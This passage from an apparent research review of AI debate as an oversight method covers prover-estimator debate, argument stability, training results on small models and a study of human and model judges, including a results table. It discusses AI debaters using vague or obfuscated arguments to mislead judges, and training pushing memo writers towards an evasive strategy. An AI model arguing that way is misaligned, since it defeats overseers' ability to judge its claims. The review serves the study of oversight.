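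They had more success with vagueness. A debater might say "traffic" early on and later claim whichever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, they save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original. This works for a language model, but a council can't save a copy of a human analyst.

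*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a newer protocol that tries to deal with obfuscation by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator can give each of the forty assumptions a probability of 97.5%. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't find an estimate to exploit.

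This protection depends on what Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, call stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the verdict on the whole. An argument that needs forty assumptions to all be true isn't stable. If each has an independent 97.5% chance of being true, the chance that all forty are true is only 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. An honest writer would therefore need a more stable argument, such as one with several separate lines of evidence, and some true conclusions may not have one.

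Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow the protocol on questions about long passages of text. The estimators' probabilities didn't become reliably better, the provers hardly changed their behaviour, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. But they list the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The result is therefore better evidence about how hard the protocol is to set up than about whether it would work with capable models.

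### Debates in prose

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues used code, logic puzzles and later mathematics. Both teams leave open whether their results carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on such tasks.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, come closer to policy memos. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people don't know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate:

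| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single advocate did, but they still did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting point. Groups of people using a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the ways of combining language-model judges significantly improved accuracy. When similar models discussed their verdicts, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, but the reverse was true when the panel was made up of different models.

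Nobody trained the debaters in this study, and each question had a known answer. Policy memos would add a difficulty because, unlike maths problems, they don't require a definite answer. If the judge decides only whether a memo's claim is true, training will push the writer towards S0, even with an honest critic. To rule out S0, the question would have to ask for a figure, and the critic could then argue about whether the memo's reasons support it.
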